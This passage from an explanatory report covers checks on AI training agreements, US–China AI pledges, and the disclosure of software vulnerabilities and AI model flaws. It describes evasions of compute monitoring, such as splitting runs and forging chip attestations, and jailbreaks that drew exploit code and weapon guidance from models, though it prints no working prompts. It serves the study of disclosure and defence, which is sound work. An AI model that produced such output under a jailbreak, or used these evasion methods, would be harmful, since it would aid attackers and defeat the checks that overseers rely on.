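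A state could stay below a threshold of 10^25 by dividing this run among four data centres with 2,500 chips each and combining the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with splitting bank transactions to avoid automatic reports. Inspectors would have to add up the computing at all the sites and find out which jobs belonged together.

*How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used in a violation. It assesses technical feasibility but not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of the states it inspects and can't enforce its rules alone, and that an equivalent body for AI would face similar constraints.

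### Snapshots of training runs

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed one of the first detailed schemes for checking training. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It would work in four steps:

1. Built-in software on each high-end chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps a record of every large training run, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model.
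3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips, read the fingerprints and check that each one matches a declared run. They can repeat parts of the run to test whether the record is genuine.
4. Inspectors track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

The sample can be fairly small. If a secret run used 1,000 of a state's 100,000 chips and each recorded a fingerprint, a random sample of 300 chips would miss all of them only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But if the state kept the 1,000 chips off the register, no sample of registered chips would reveal them.

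The owner could also rewrite the software that makes the fingerprints, or invent a training record that fits them. A later method by Shavit, Choi and Duvenaud can detect some invented records, but the auditor has to see the developer's data and weights, which a developer would be least willing to show to a rival state. The scheme is therefore still a research design, and although parts of it have been tested, inspectors could not use it today.

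### Layers and fingerprints

Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) responds to such weaknesses by proposing six layers of verification, so that a state that defeats one would still have to defeat the others. One layer consists of security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers.

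If each of the six layers had an independent 50 percent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6 percent of the time. But if a security service frightened every employee into silence, it could defeat the three human layers together, and the chance that the other three would also miss the violation would be one in eight. Baker and colleagues therefore wanted the layers to be largely independent. They acknowledged that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

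The layer inside the chips is particularly doubtful between adversaries, because a host could forge attestations with the same cheap devices that researchers have used. The monitor could supply the processor instead, but then the host would have to trust that hardware next to its own most valuable secrets.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to avoid this choice by fingerprinting all the data that enters or leaves a cluster of AI chips, without any processor that both sides must trust. This resembles Simmons's final scheme, in which each side trusted only its own part. The fingerprints are raw evidence of how the owner used the cluster, so inspectors would still need other methods to check whether the declared calculations were correct and allowed. The method does not cover undeclared chips, so a state could defeat it by training in an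 undeclared building, as it could with Shavit's snapshots. By mid-2026 the work had reached a machine learning conference but was still far from use in a treaty.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with hidden sites, and start by requiring states to declare all the nuclear material in their territory and where it is. An AI agreement may reasonably be able to track chips instead, as long as few factories can make the best ones. But rules about research would be harder to check than rules about large clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check research rules, and warns that work on verification could also teach people how to evade the rules or misuse the monitoring.

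Even good monitoring may become less adequate over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. In the model, an agreement is sustainable if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. If a secret project needed a year when the pause began, a country with twice the computing power might need only six months. Inspections every nine months, frequent enough at first, would then be too far apart. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast, but the model suggests that negotiators should let inspections become more frequent as computing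 power grows.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The US and China have not agreed to any limit on training, so they have nothing of this kind to verify yet. Their presidents met in Washington in September 2026, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

Both governments then published lists of what they had settled. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November, which Berkowitz's *U.S. and China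 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also reports. Neither government's text defines an incident or requires a government to report one.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) said the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. But it quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stability between the countries "more durable and institutionalized".

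Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second wording is narrower and might allow a drone to choose to fire on a single truck without human involvement, which the first would rule out.

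The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement on AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should strengthen coordination to guard against AI's risks and always keep it under human control. This aim is broader than the military agreement and contains no rule that either country could break. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work.

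| Promise | Where it appears | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an AI dialogue | Both governments' September texts | Yes, by attending |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September texts | It can test the line, but can't know what the other side leaves unreported |
| Conclude a memorandum on military crises | China's September text | Yes, since both must agree to it |
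| Keep AI under human control | Xi's remarks in China's November account | No, because nobody has defined it |
| Involve a human in major military operations | Bessent's spoken account | No known method |

Cryptography could help a little with the last promise. Before each strike, an officer would sign an approval naming the target and time, and the government would publish a hash commitment to the approval. The target would stay secret until the government chose to reveal it to an arbiter. A rival could also count the strikes it observed and ask for a commitment for each one.

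All of this uses existing technology, but it would show only that something with access to the officer's key signed in time. A government in a hurry could give the key to the AI system, which would sign every approval within a millisecond. Even if the officer kept the key, nobody could prove that the officer had considered the target before signing. People were involved in the decision to strike the school in Minab, and by most accounts they relied on an outdated record. Even if an inspector could confirm that the software required human approval, the host could replace the software after the inspector left.

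A promise that nobody can verify may still hold if both sides want to keep it, and neither government benefits from a war started by a machine's mistake. The incident channel could help by letting one side ask about an alarming event before it responds. But if one side asks whether the other caused a false alert about an airliner, a signature on a denial would show which government sent it but not whether it was true.

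## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and the argument for it

Software security also depends on promises that nobody can enforce. Someone who reports a vulnerability to a vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) promises to keep it secret for a while, and the vendor promises to fix it. Neither can be sure that the other will keep their promise, or that an attacker hasn't already found the same vulnerability.

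### Four options for a finder

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially built image file can take over the program that displays pictures to the air-surveillance unit's duty officer. The researcher has four options:

- Say nothing. The vulnerability stays in the program until somebody else finds it.
- Sell it. Criminals, brokers and governments all buy vulnerabilities. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, write that malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the vendor.
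- Publish at once, which security researchers call full disclosure. The vendor, the users and the attackers all learn the details at the same time.
- Coordinate. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher privately tells those who can fix the vulnerability, sometimes through a bug bounty, and times publication to the fix.

Coordinated disclosure used to be called "responsible disclosure". Researchers who published immediately objected that the name made them irresponsible by definition, however badly the vendor had behaved. In July 2010 Google's security team complained that some vendors were using the label to delay fixes for years. Microsoft switched to "coordinated" the same month. The older name is still used in places. A norm that a group of United Nations experts agreed in 2015 encourages "responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities, according to the think tank interface,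 and Schneier (2025) used "responsible disclosure" in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*.

### A normal case

1. Report. The researcher sends the vendor a description of the vulnerability, a way to reproduce it and a proposed publication date, say 90 days away.
2. Acknowledgement. The vendor confirms that it has the report and accepts the date. This starts the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy.
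3. Triage. The vendor checks that the vulnerability is real and decides how urgent it is. A valid report may have to wait behind worse ones.
4. Fix. Programmers find the cause, write a patch and test it.
5. CVE number. The vendor or another authorised body assigns an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, such as CVE-2021-44228. Without one, the unit's engineers might not realise that a patch they have installed fixes the vulnerability they read about in the news.
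6. Advisory. The vendor releases the patch with a notice that says which versions are vulnerable and what users should do. The embargo ends, and the researcher may publish the details.
7. Deployment. The unit installs the patch. Until it does, its computers are as vulnerable as before, and attackers can now study the patch.

*Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) explains that an embargo is an informal agreement, not a contract. Any participant can leave at any time, although others may then refuse to cooperate with them in later cases. The researcher has the stronger bargaining position at first. If the researcher offers 45 days and the vendor wants 90, Householder advises the vendor to accept the 45 and then ask for more, because a refusal leaves the researcher free to publish immediately. He also advises against starting an embargo once the vulnerability or an exploit for it is public,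 or once attacks have begun.

### When many vendors share a vulnerability

A vulnerability may lie in an image-decoding library that hundreds of companies have built into their products. If one company patches early, it reveals the vulnerability in all the others' products. In such cases, a researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which works out which vendors are affected, contacts them and negotiates a common disclosure date. Researchers also go to CERT/CC when a vendor doesn't respond, which Householder describes as very common.

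CERT/CC's *States* describes a case with 200 vendors as large but not unusual. In December 2021, CERT/CC notified about 1,600 vendors of a vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used logging library, after the details had become public.

Householder designed the Vultron protocol to help people and software keep track of such cases. It describes each case with three sets of states:

| What it tracks | States | Who has one |
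|---|---|---|
| Report | Start, Received, Invalid, Valid, Accepted, Deferred, Closed | Each participant |
| Embargo | None, Proposed, Active, Revise, Exited | The whole case |
| Case | Whether the vendor knows, a fix is ready, users have the fix, the public knows, an exploit is public, and attacks have occurred | The first three vary by vendor; the rest are the same for everyone |

The protocol also specifies which state changes are allowed. A report goes from Received to Valid or Invalid, and an Invalid report can become Valid if the researcher supplies more evidence. A Valid report becomes Accepted, meaning that work has begun, or Deferred. If one vendor asks for another month, the embargo moves from Active to Revise, but the old date stays in force until the participants accept the new one. If an exploit appears, the participants can end the embargo early by moving it to Exited, which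 is final.

Multiplying the possibilities gives 1,400 combinations for each participant, of which 352 can occur. Householder ranks the possible orders of events. In the best one, users have the fix before the public knows of the vulnerability, which usually requires a vendor that can update its customers' machines itself. The worst is an attack before the vendor knows of the vulnerability. CERT/CC's *Message Types* reduces the protocol to one rule, that participants should tell each other whenever their state changes. Following the rule can prevent misunderstandings but doesn't force a vendor to write a patch.

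### Project Zero's deadlines

Many researchers put pressure on vendors by setting a deadline. The best-known policy comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own. It used to give vendors 90 days to release a patch. If they met the deadline, it waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install the patch.

On 13 November 2026 the team replaced this with a simpler rule, which Silvanovich (2026) calls "Full 90" in *Policy and Disclosure*. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a vulnerability, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The table shows when Project Zero would publish under each rule. The dates for the old rule come from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

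| Patch released | Old rule | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, 23 days before the patch | Day 30, 53 days before the patch |

For now, a vendor that patches quickly gets more time to distribute the patch than before, and a slow one gets less. Project Zero may publish sooner if the vendor asks or the details are already public. If attackers are already using the vulnerability, a separate Google policy usually gives the vendor seven days. The team has made rare exceptions, such as for the processor vulnerabilities Spectre and Meltdown.

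Silvanovich says the team is shortening the deadline because AI helps attackers find vulnerabilities and work out exploits from patches much faster. The team is doing this gradually because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose users and that some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline.

Many vendors will find it hard to fix a vulnerability within 30 days. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 reports from that year with a recorded fix time. Vendors took more than 30 days to fix 38 of these, or two-thirds, and more than 60 days to fix 21. Another six were past their deadline and still unfixed, five of them in Google's own products.

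### Five premises

The argument for coordination is that a short period of secrecy protects users better than immediate publication does. It has five premises:

1. The finder knows something that attackers do not.
2. Rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same vulnerability, is slow compared with repair.
3. The vendor will repair the vulnerability if it has time and a deadline.
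4. Everyone who learns the secret can keep it.
5. The fix reaches users before an attacker can build an exploit from it.

Most of the evidence on these premises is now historical, because researchers gathered it before AI tools could find vulnerabilities in large numbers.

Attackers have no reason to reveal which vulnerabilities they know about, so it is hard to find out. Google (2015) argued that attackers put considerably more effort into research than defenders do, so a vulnerability that its own researchers found in a prominent target was "often already known by advanced and stealthy actors". If so, secrecy often failed to protect users against intelligence services, the air-surveillance unit's main worry, although it did protect them against ordinary criminals.

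### How often people find the same vulnerability

Two studies published in 2017 estimated the rate of rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, used a small private collection of zero-days. According to Herr and colleagues, it found that other people discovered and publicly disclosed an average of 5.76 percent of the vulnerabilities within a year, and less than 1 percent within 90 days. RAND's press release, quoted by the security company Flashpoint, put the average time from private discovery to public disclosure at 6.9 years.

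Herr and colleagues instead searched the records of four software projects, mostly for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phones) | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 3.5% |
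| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The studies differ most over the length of a typical embargo. Within one month of the first report, someone else had reported 6.9 percent of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 13.9 percent of the Android ones, whereas RAND's figure was less than 1 percent within three months.

Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap to different data and methods. RAND started with vulnerabilities kept private, which may have been unusually hard to find, and counted only those that later became public, so it missed attackers who found one and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues started with reported vulnerabilities, often in code that many others were searching with similar tools, which probably makes their rates too high for obscure vulnerabilities. But they could see duplicates only until the patch came out, and criminals rarely file reports, both of which lower the measured rates.

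The records were also unreliable. Two teams found the Heartbleed vulnerability in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one. The first version of the study gave a yearly rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 percent, as Naked Security reported, but Herr and colleagues lowered their estimates after discovering that Google's testing software had generated many of the Chrome duplicates.

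Neither study measured the chance that an attacker will find the vulnerability during the embargo, and the argument depends on that chance. Still, both suggested that most embargoes would end before anyone else found the vulnerability.

If the rediscovery rate were close to zero, a patch could do more harm than good by revealing a vulnerability that attackers would never have found. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned for this reason whether looking for vulnerabilities was worthwhile. Andy Ozment replied the same year that he had found a rediscovery rate of just under 8 percent in Microsoft's security bulletins. Coordinated disclosure therefore makes most sense when rediscovery is common enough to justify a repair but slow enough to allow time for one.

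### Repair, secrecy and delivery

The evidence that deadlines work is fairly strong. Before adopting them, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). From Project Zero's start to July 2025, vendors fixed 95.5 percent of 2,131 vulnerabilities before the deadline. But Project Zero is famous and its reports are unusually thorough. It acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over others that have no deadline, so an unknown researcher might get a slower response.

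Deadlines also cause disputes. In January 2015, Google published a Windows vulnerability two days before Microsoft's patch, as eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* describes. Google's Project Zero then introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch nearly ready. The November 2026 policy abolishes the grace period, so these disputes may return.

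There is less evidence on whether people keep embargoes. Householder says embargoes fail more often when they involve more people or last longer, and Project Zero says sharing its reports more widely has increased the risk of leaks. If each vendor independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking, an embargo among six vendors would fail about 6 percent of the time, and one among 200 about 87 percent of the time. The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown lasted about seven months but ended several days early, after outsiders began to work out the problem from public changes to Linux.

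The weakest premise, even before AI, was that fixes reach users before attackers can exploit the vulnerabilities. Project Zero had seen attackers study patches and quickly work out the details of a vulnerability, even when the vendor and the researcher withheld them. Users often waited much longer for the fix. Willis (2025) describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a chip maker, for example, has fixed its driver but the phone makers that use it have not yet included the fix in their updates. For 46 of the 57 reports from 2026, Project Zero did not know when the fix first reached a user's device.

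### The case for publishing at once

Supporters of full disclosure argue that secrecy mainly protects vendors. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of *Taking Stock*, made this case in a 2007 essay. In his account, companies treated vulnerabilities as a public-relations problem because the harm from attacks fell on their customers. They ignored private reports or threatened the researchers who sent them, and took repairs seriously only when researchers started publishing. Secrecy also stops users from judging their own risk. Someone who knows about a vulnerability can switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine, even if no patch exists.

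The usual reply is that few users can act on technical details, while criminals can. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 vulnerabilities before a patch was available, and it believes this made little difference to attackers, because each was usually only one part of a working attack. But these were a small minority of its reports, and vendors had already had about three months to prepare. Publishing every vulnerability on the day it is discovered could have much worse effects.

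Vendors' behavior before researchers set disclosure deadlines suggests that supporters of full disclosure were right about incentives. A researcher who could never publish would have little leverage over a slow vendor. A deadline keeps the threat of publication while giving the vendor a chance to fix the vulnerability first.

The air-surveillance unit might well prefer immediate publication, because its engineers could disconnect the display program the same day and its likely attacker may already know about the vulnerability. Immediate publication would leave a hospital that runs the same program without security staff worse off. The researcher can't publish to only one of them. A coordinator could warn the unit privately, but this would add another participant who might leak the secret.

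## Reporting flaws in AI systems

Coordinated disclosure works for software because the finder and the vendor can usually agree on what counts as a vulnerability, reproduce it and remove its cause. They may be unable to do any of this with a flaw in a trained model, and competing companies' models may have the same flaw.

### Whether a bad answer is a vulnerability

The CVE system, which gives vulnerabilities their identifiers, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets instructions for building a weapon. The user hasn't read any private data or altered anything, and the service is still running, so the definition hardly covers the jailbreak. It also doesn't cover a hiring model that marks down women, since nobody has exploited anything.

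*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to anything that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A company that releases a bare model and promises nothing about its behaviour would have few flaws under the first definition, but could have many under the second because it covers implicit policies.

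A single mistake is rarely worth reporting, because everyone expects models to make some. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. The vendor learns almost nothing from one missed email, but a report of an easy way to get any message past the filter is valuable.

Some people think flaws in AI systems need no special category. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) explains the reasoning: if an attacker can make an assistant leak customers' records, the vendor should fix it, whether the attack used a malformed database query or a sentence in an email. On this view, concern about jailbreaks mostly reflects higher expectations of AI than of other software, since nobody blames a spell-checker for correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. The argument is convincing for prompt injection but weaker for jailbreaks, because a vendor that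 trains its model to refuse certain requests, and advertises this, has set a security policy that a jailbreak violates.

### Fixes that leave the cause in place

A jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic repaired the flaw by training a new classifier to screen requests, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Because it is a filter around the model, the model itself presumably kept the ability that the researchers had reached.

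Piao and colleagues found only two vendors that refuse reports on the ground that no real patch is possible, compared with eight that exclude flaws for having no demonstrable impact. The researchers quote OpenAI's statement that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google's that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that companies can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The two positions are compatible, because blocking one technique can take days or weeks, while nobody knows how to remove the weakness that makes jailbreaks possible. An embargo only has to last until the technique is blocked, although it is harder to say when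 the block is good enough.

A fixed flaw can also return when the vendor trains the next version. Cattell and colleagues therefore want vendors to keep the examples from each accepted report and regularly retest the system on them.

### Flaws shared between companies

A coordinator can work out which vendors use a faulty software library. But models from different companies may share a flaw without sharing any code, so the only way to find out which ones are affected is to try the attack on each. Shared flaws are common, and many of the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition also worked on other companies' models.

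Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for figures on how much the members use it. Many companies also build applications on someone else's model without saying whose, so a researcher who finds a flaw in such an application may not know which company could fix it.

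### Flaws that appear only some of the time

Five of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' study gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI flaws. If a jailbreak works on one try in ten, a vendor's employee who tries it five times has a 59 percent chance of seeing it fail every time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59), and may close the report as invalid. The employee would need 29 tries to have at least a 95 percent chance of seeing it work once or more.

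The model may also have changed since the researcher tested it, often without a version number that users can see. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reporting the flaw reached it (such as through a website or another company's product) and that person's location. Most forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave a blank box for the other details.

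### What vendors accept

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, using data up to August 2025. They found that 36 percent had no public reporting channel and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that develop their own models, 8 percent had no channel and 48 percent mentioned AI. The table shows how many policies accepted or excluded some common types of report.

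| Type of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because only 48 vendors mentioned AI at all. Still, vendors clearly prefer reports about threats to their data and property to reports about the content their models produce. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of publicly reported AI incidents, but only 5 percent of vendors accepted reports about them. News coverage probably exaggerates this gap, since a data theft that gets little publicity is less likely to be recorded in an incident database than a chatbot's offensive output.

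The researchers sorted the vendors into three groups:

- 46 proactive vendors, which say what AI reports they accept or direct them to a separate channel;
- 115 silent vendors, which have a reporting channel but say nothing about AI;
- 103 restrictive vendors, of which 96 have no channel and 7 refuse AI reports.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix flaws in its AI systems. This was true of the company behind Cursor, a coding tool, which had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. A proactive vendor may refuse the most dangerous reports. Piao and colleagues put Google and Meta among the most supportive vendors, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, both companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

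### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

- Many researchers don't know that the channels exist, or how they work.
- Each system accepts different kinds of flaw and classifies them differently.
- The forms collect inconsistent information, with anything from 7 fields to 53.
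- Recipients rarely pass reports on to others who are affected.
- Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as child sexual abuse images.

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Nine provide a route to publication, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations.

FLARE-AI, the system these researchers built, is meant to let a reporter fill in one form instead of many:

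1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.
2. The other two answers determine whether the form treats the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard (conditions that could lead to an incident). The reporter then sees only the relevant questions.
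3. The reporter fills in six required fields and, if willing, up to 30 in all.
4. The software produces a file that other computers can read and suggests recipients. It picks the developers of the models named in the report, CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities, CISA for government coordination, and public databases for incidents that have caused harm.
5. The reporter downloads the file and chooses who gets it. FLARE-AI does not need to keep a copy.

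When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. They called the system a demo that so far delivered reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason for leaving storage and delivery to the reporter.

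### Who judges a report

A vendor can still reject a flaw report submitted through a form, so Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes. The vendor would first publish a detailed model card, a document that states what the model is for, how well it performs and which weaknesses the vendor doesn't intend to fix. A researcher would then submit examples that appear to contradict the card. The vendor could reject them as unsupported, out of scope or statistically biased, and the researcher could appeal. The panel could look at the vendor's confidential data before deciding.

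Suppose the vendor promises in the card that the air-surveillance classifier labels no more than one airliner in 1,000 as military. A researcher submits 50 mislabelled airliners. If they came from a fair sample of 100,000 airliner images, the error rate is 0.05 percent, half the promised limit, and the vendor is right to reject the report. But if all 50 have the same paint scheme, and the classifier nearly always mislabels it, an adversary could exploit the error. The panel should then accept the report, even though the average error rate is within the limit, provided the card covers deliberate attacks.

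That condition is the proposal's main weakness, because the vendor writes the card and can exclude whatever it likes. Cattell and colleagues would let the panel consider uses that have become common even if the card doesn't mention them. They organised a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, with model cards, statistical reports and independent judges. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier proposal, say it showed that the approach is feasible at scale. But a conference exercise can't show whether a company would accept a costly ruling about its main product.

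Vendors also disagree about severity. The US government considered the Amazon report serious enough to impose export controls, but Anthropic said that the technique in it gave access only to routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic later drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

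A jailbreak that got a model to discover the Log4j vulnerability would have scored high on the scale in December 2021, but would score zero today because every scanner detects that vulnerability. Graders may raise a score if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. The scale is an early draft and covers only hacking, so it would not help grade a flaw that causes an airliner to be mislabelled.

### Bounties, secrecy and legal protection

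Some vendors pay for reports. Piao and colleagues found 33 bug bounties with public information on rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for these flaws as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more and four paid less. Bounties can also reveal problems before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers not yet deployed publicly.

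The main objection is to the conditions for taking part. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, as Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* explains. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them, and that OpenAI's covers all prompts and findings. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same flaw. Unlike an ordinary embargo, which ends after a few months, these agreements have no end date.

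After the government's intervention, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing an agreement. Reporters aren't paid, but they can tell other vendors and publish their findings at a time coordinated with Anthropic.

Researchers outside these programmes may have no effective way to report flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain the lack of a personal response in such cases, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this was xAI's reason.

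Testers face legal risks too, because trying to get harmful answers usually breaks a vendor's terms of use. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67 percent of policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18 percent of those that did not. If a policy excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not protect someone who reports one. A vendor's promise also can't bind prosecutors or other companies.

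In July 2022, experts at a workshop held by Georgetown University's CSET and Stanford saw no need yet to amend anti-hacking laws for attacks on AI. That was before ChatGPT brought in large numbers of amateur testers. Vendors have some reason to be cautious, because criminals can claim to be testers, as the hackers who misused Claude in 2025 did. A safe harbour that requires a prompt private report and forbids touching other people's data would give such criminals little protection.

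For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third-party clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who is submitting, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once under a limited embargo. It would then pay the researcher and publish statistics on how long fixes took. Until then, they ask developers to publish their grading rules, accept reports all year, share jailbreak data with each other, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or had a reasonable time to do so. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so he has a professional interest in such a system. The proposal depends on developers agreeing to fund and obey a body that could embarrass them.

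### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix

Publishing a software vulnerability helps attackers until users install the patch. If a model's flaw has no fix, publishing it could help attackers for as long as people use the model. The worry is greatest for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't update existing copies or force their owners to keep a filter.

Keeping a flaw secret is also risky, because other vendors can't protect models that they don't know are vulnerable, and attackers may find the flaw anyway. How much publication helps also depends on what the public can do with the information. If an assistant follows instructions hidden in emails, its owner can stop it from sending files, even without a fix for the model. But if a jailbreak helps someone make a weapon, knowing about the jailbreak doesn't help potential victims protect themselves.

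This favours telling all affected vendors in confidence, publishing the flaw's existence and severity, and withholding the working prompt. Customers would know enough to restrict what their systems can do. Attackers would learn that a method exists, which might encourage them to look for it, but they would still have to find it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal is close to this, though it doesn't remove the risk of leaks.

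### A commercial model in military use

Suppose the air-surveillance unit's classifier is a modified copy of a commercial model. An outside researcher testing the public version finds that a certain pattern on an airliner makes the model misclassify the plane as a military aircraft three times in ten. The researcher doesn't know that any military uses the model.

| Who gets the report | What they would probably do | What could go wrong |
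|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Try to reproduce the flaw, then retrain or filter the public model | It calls the flaw an ordinary error, or does not fix customers' modified copies |
| CERT/CC | Look for other affected vendors and negotiate a publication date | It does not know about the military customer |
| CISA | Warn civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure | Its form is for security incidents, and nobody has attacked yet |
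| MITRE ATLAS | Add the method to its records of attacks on AI | Its purpose is to improve understanding of attacks, not to arrange a repair |

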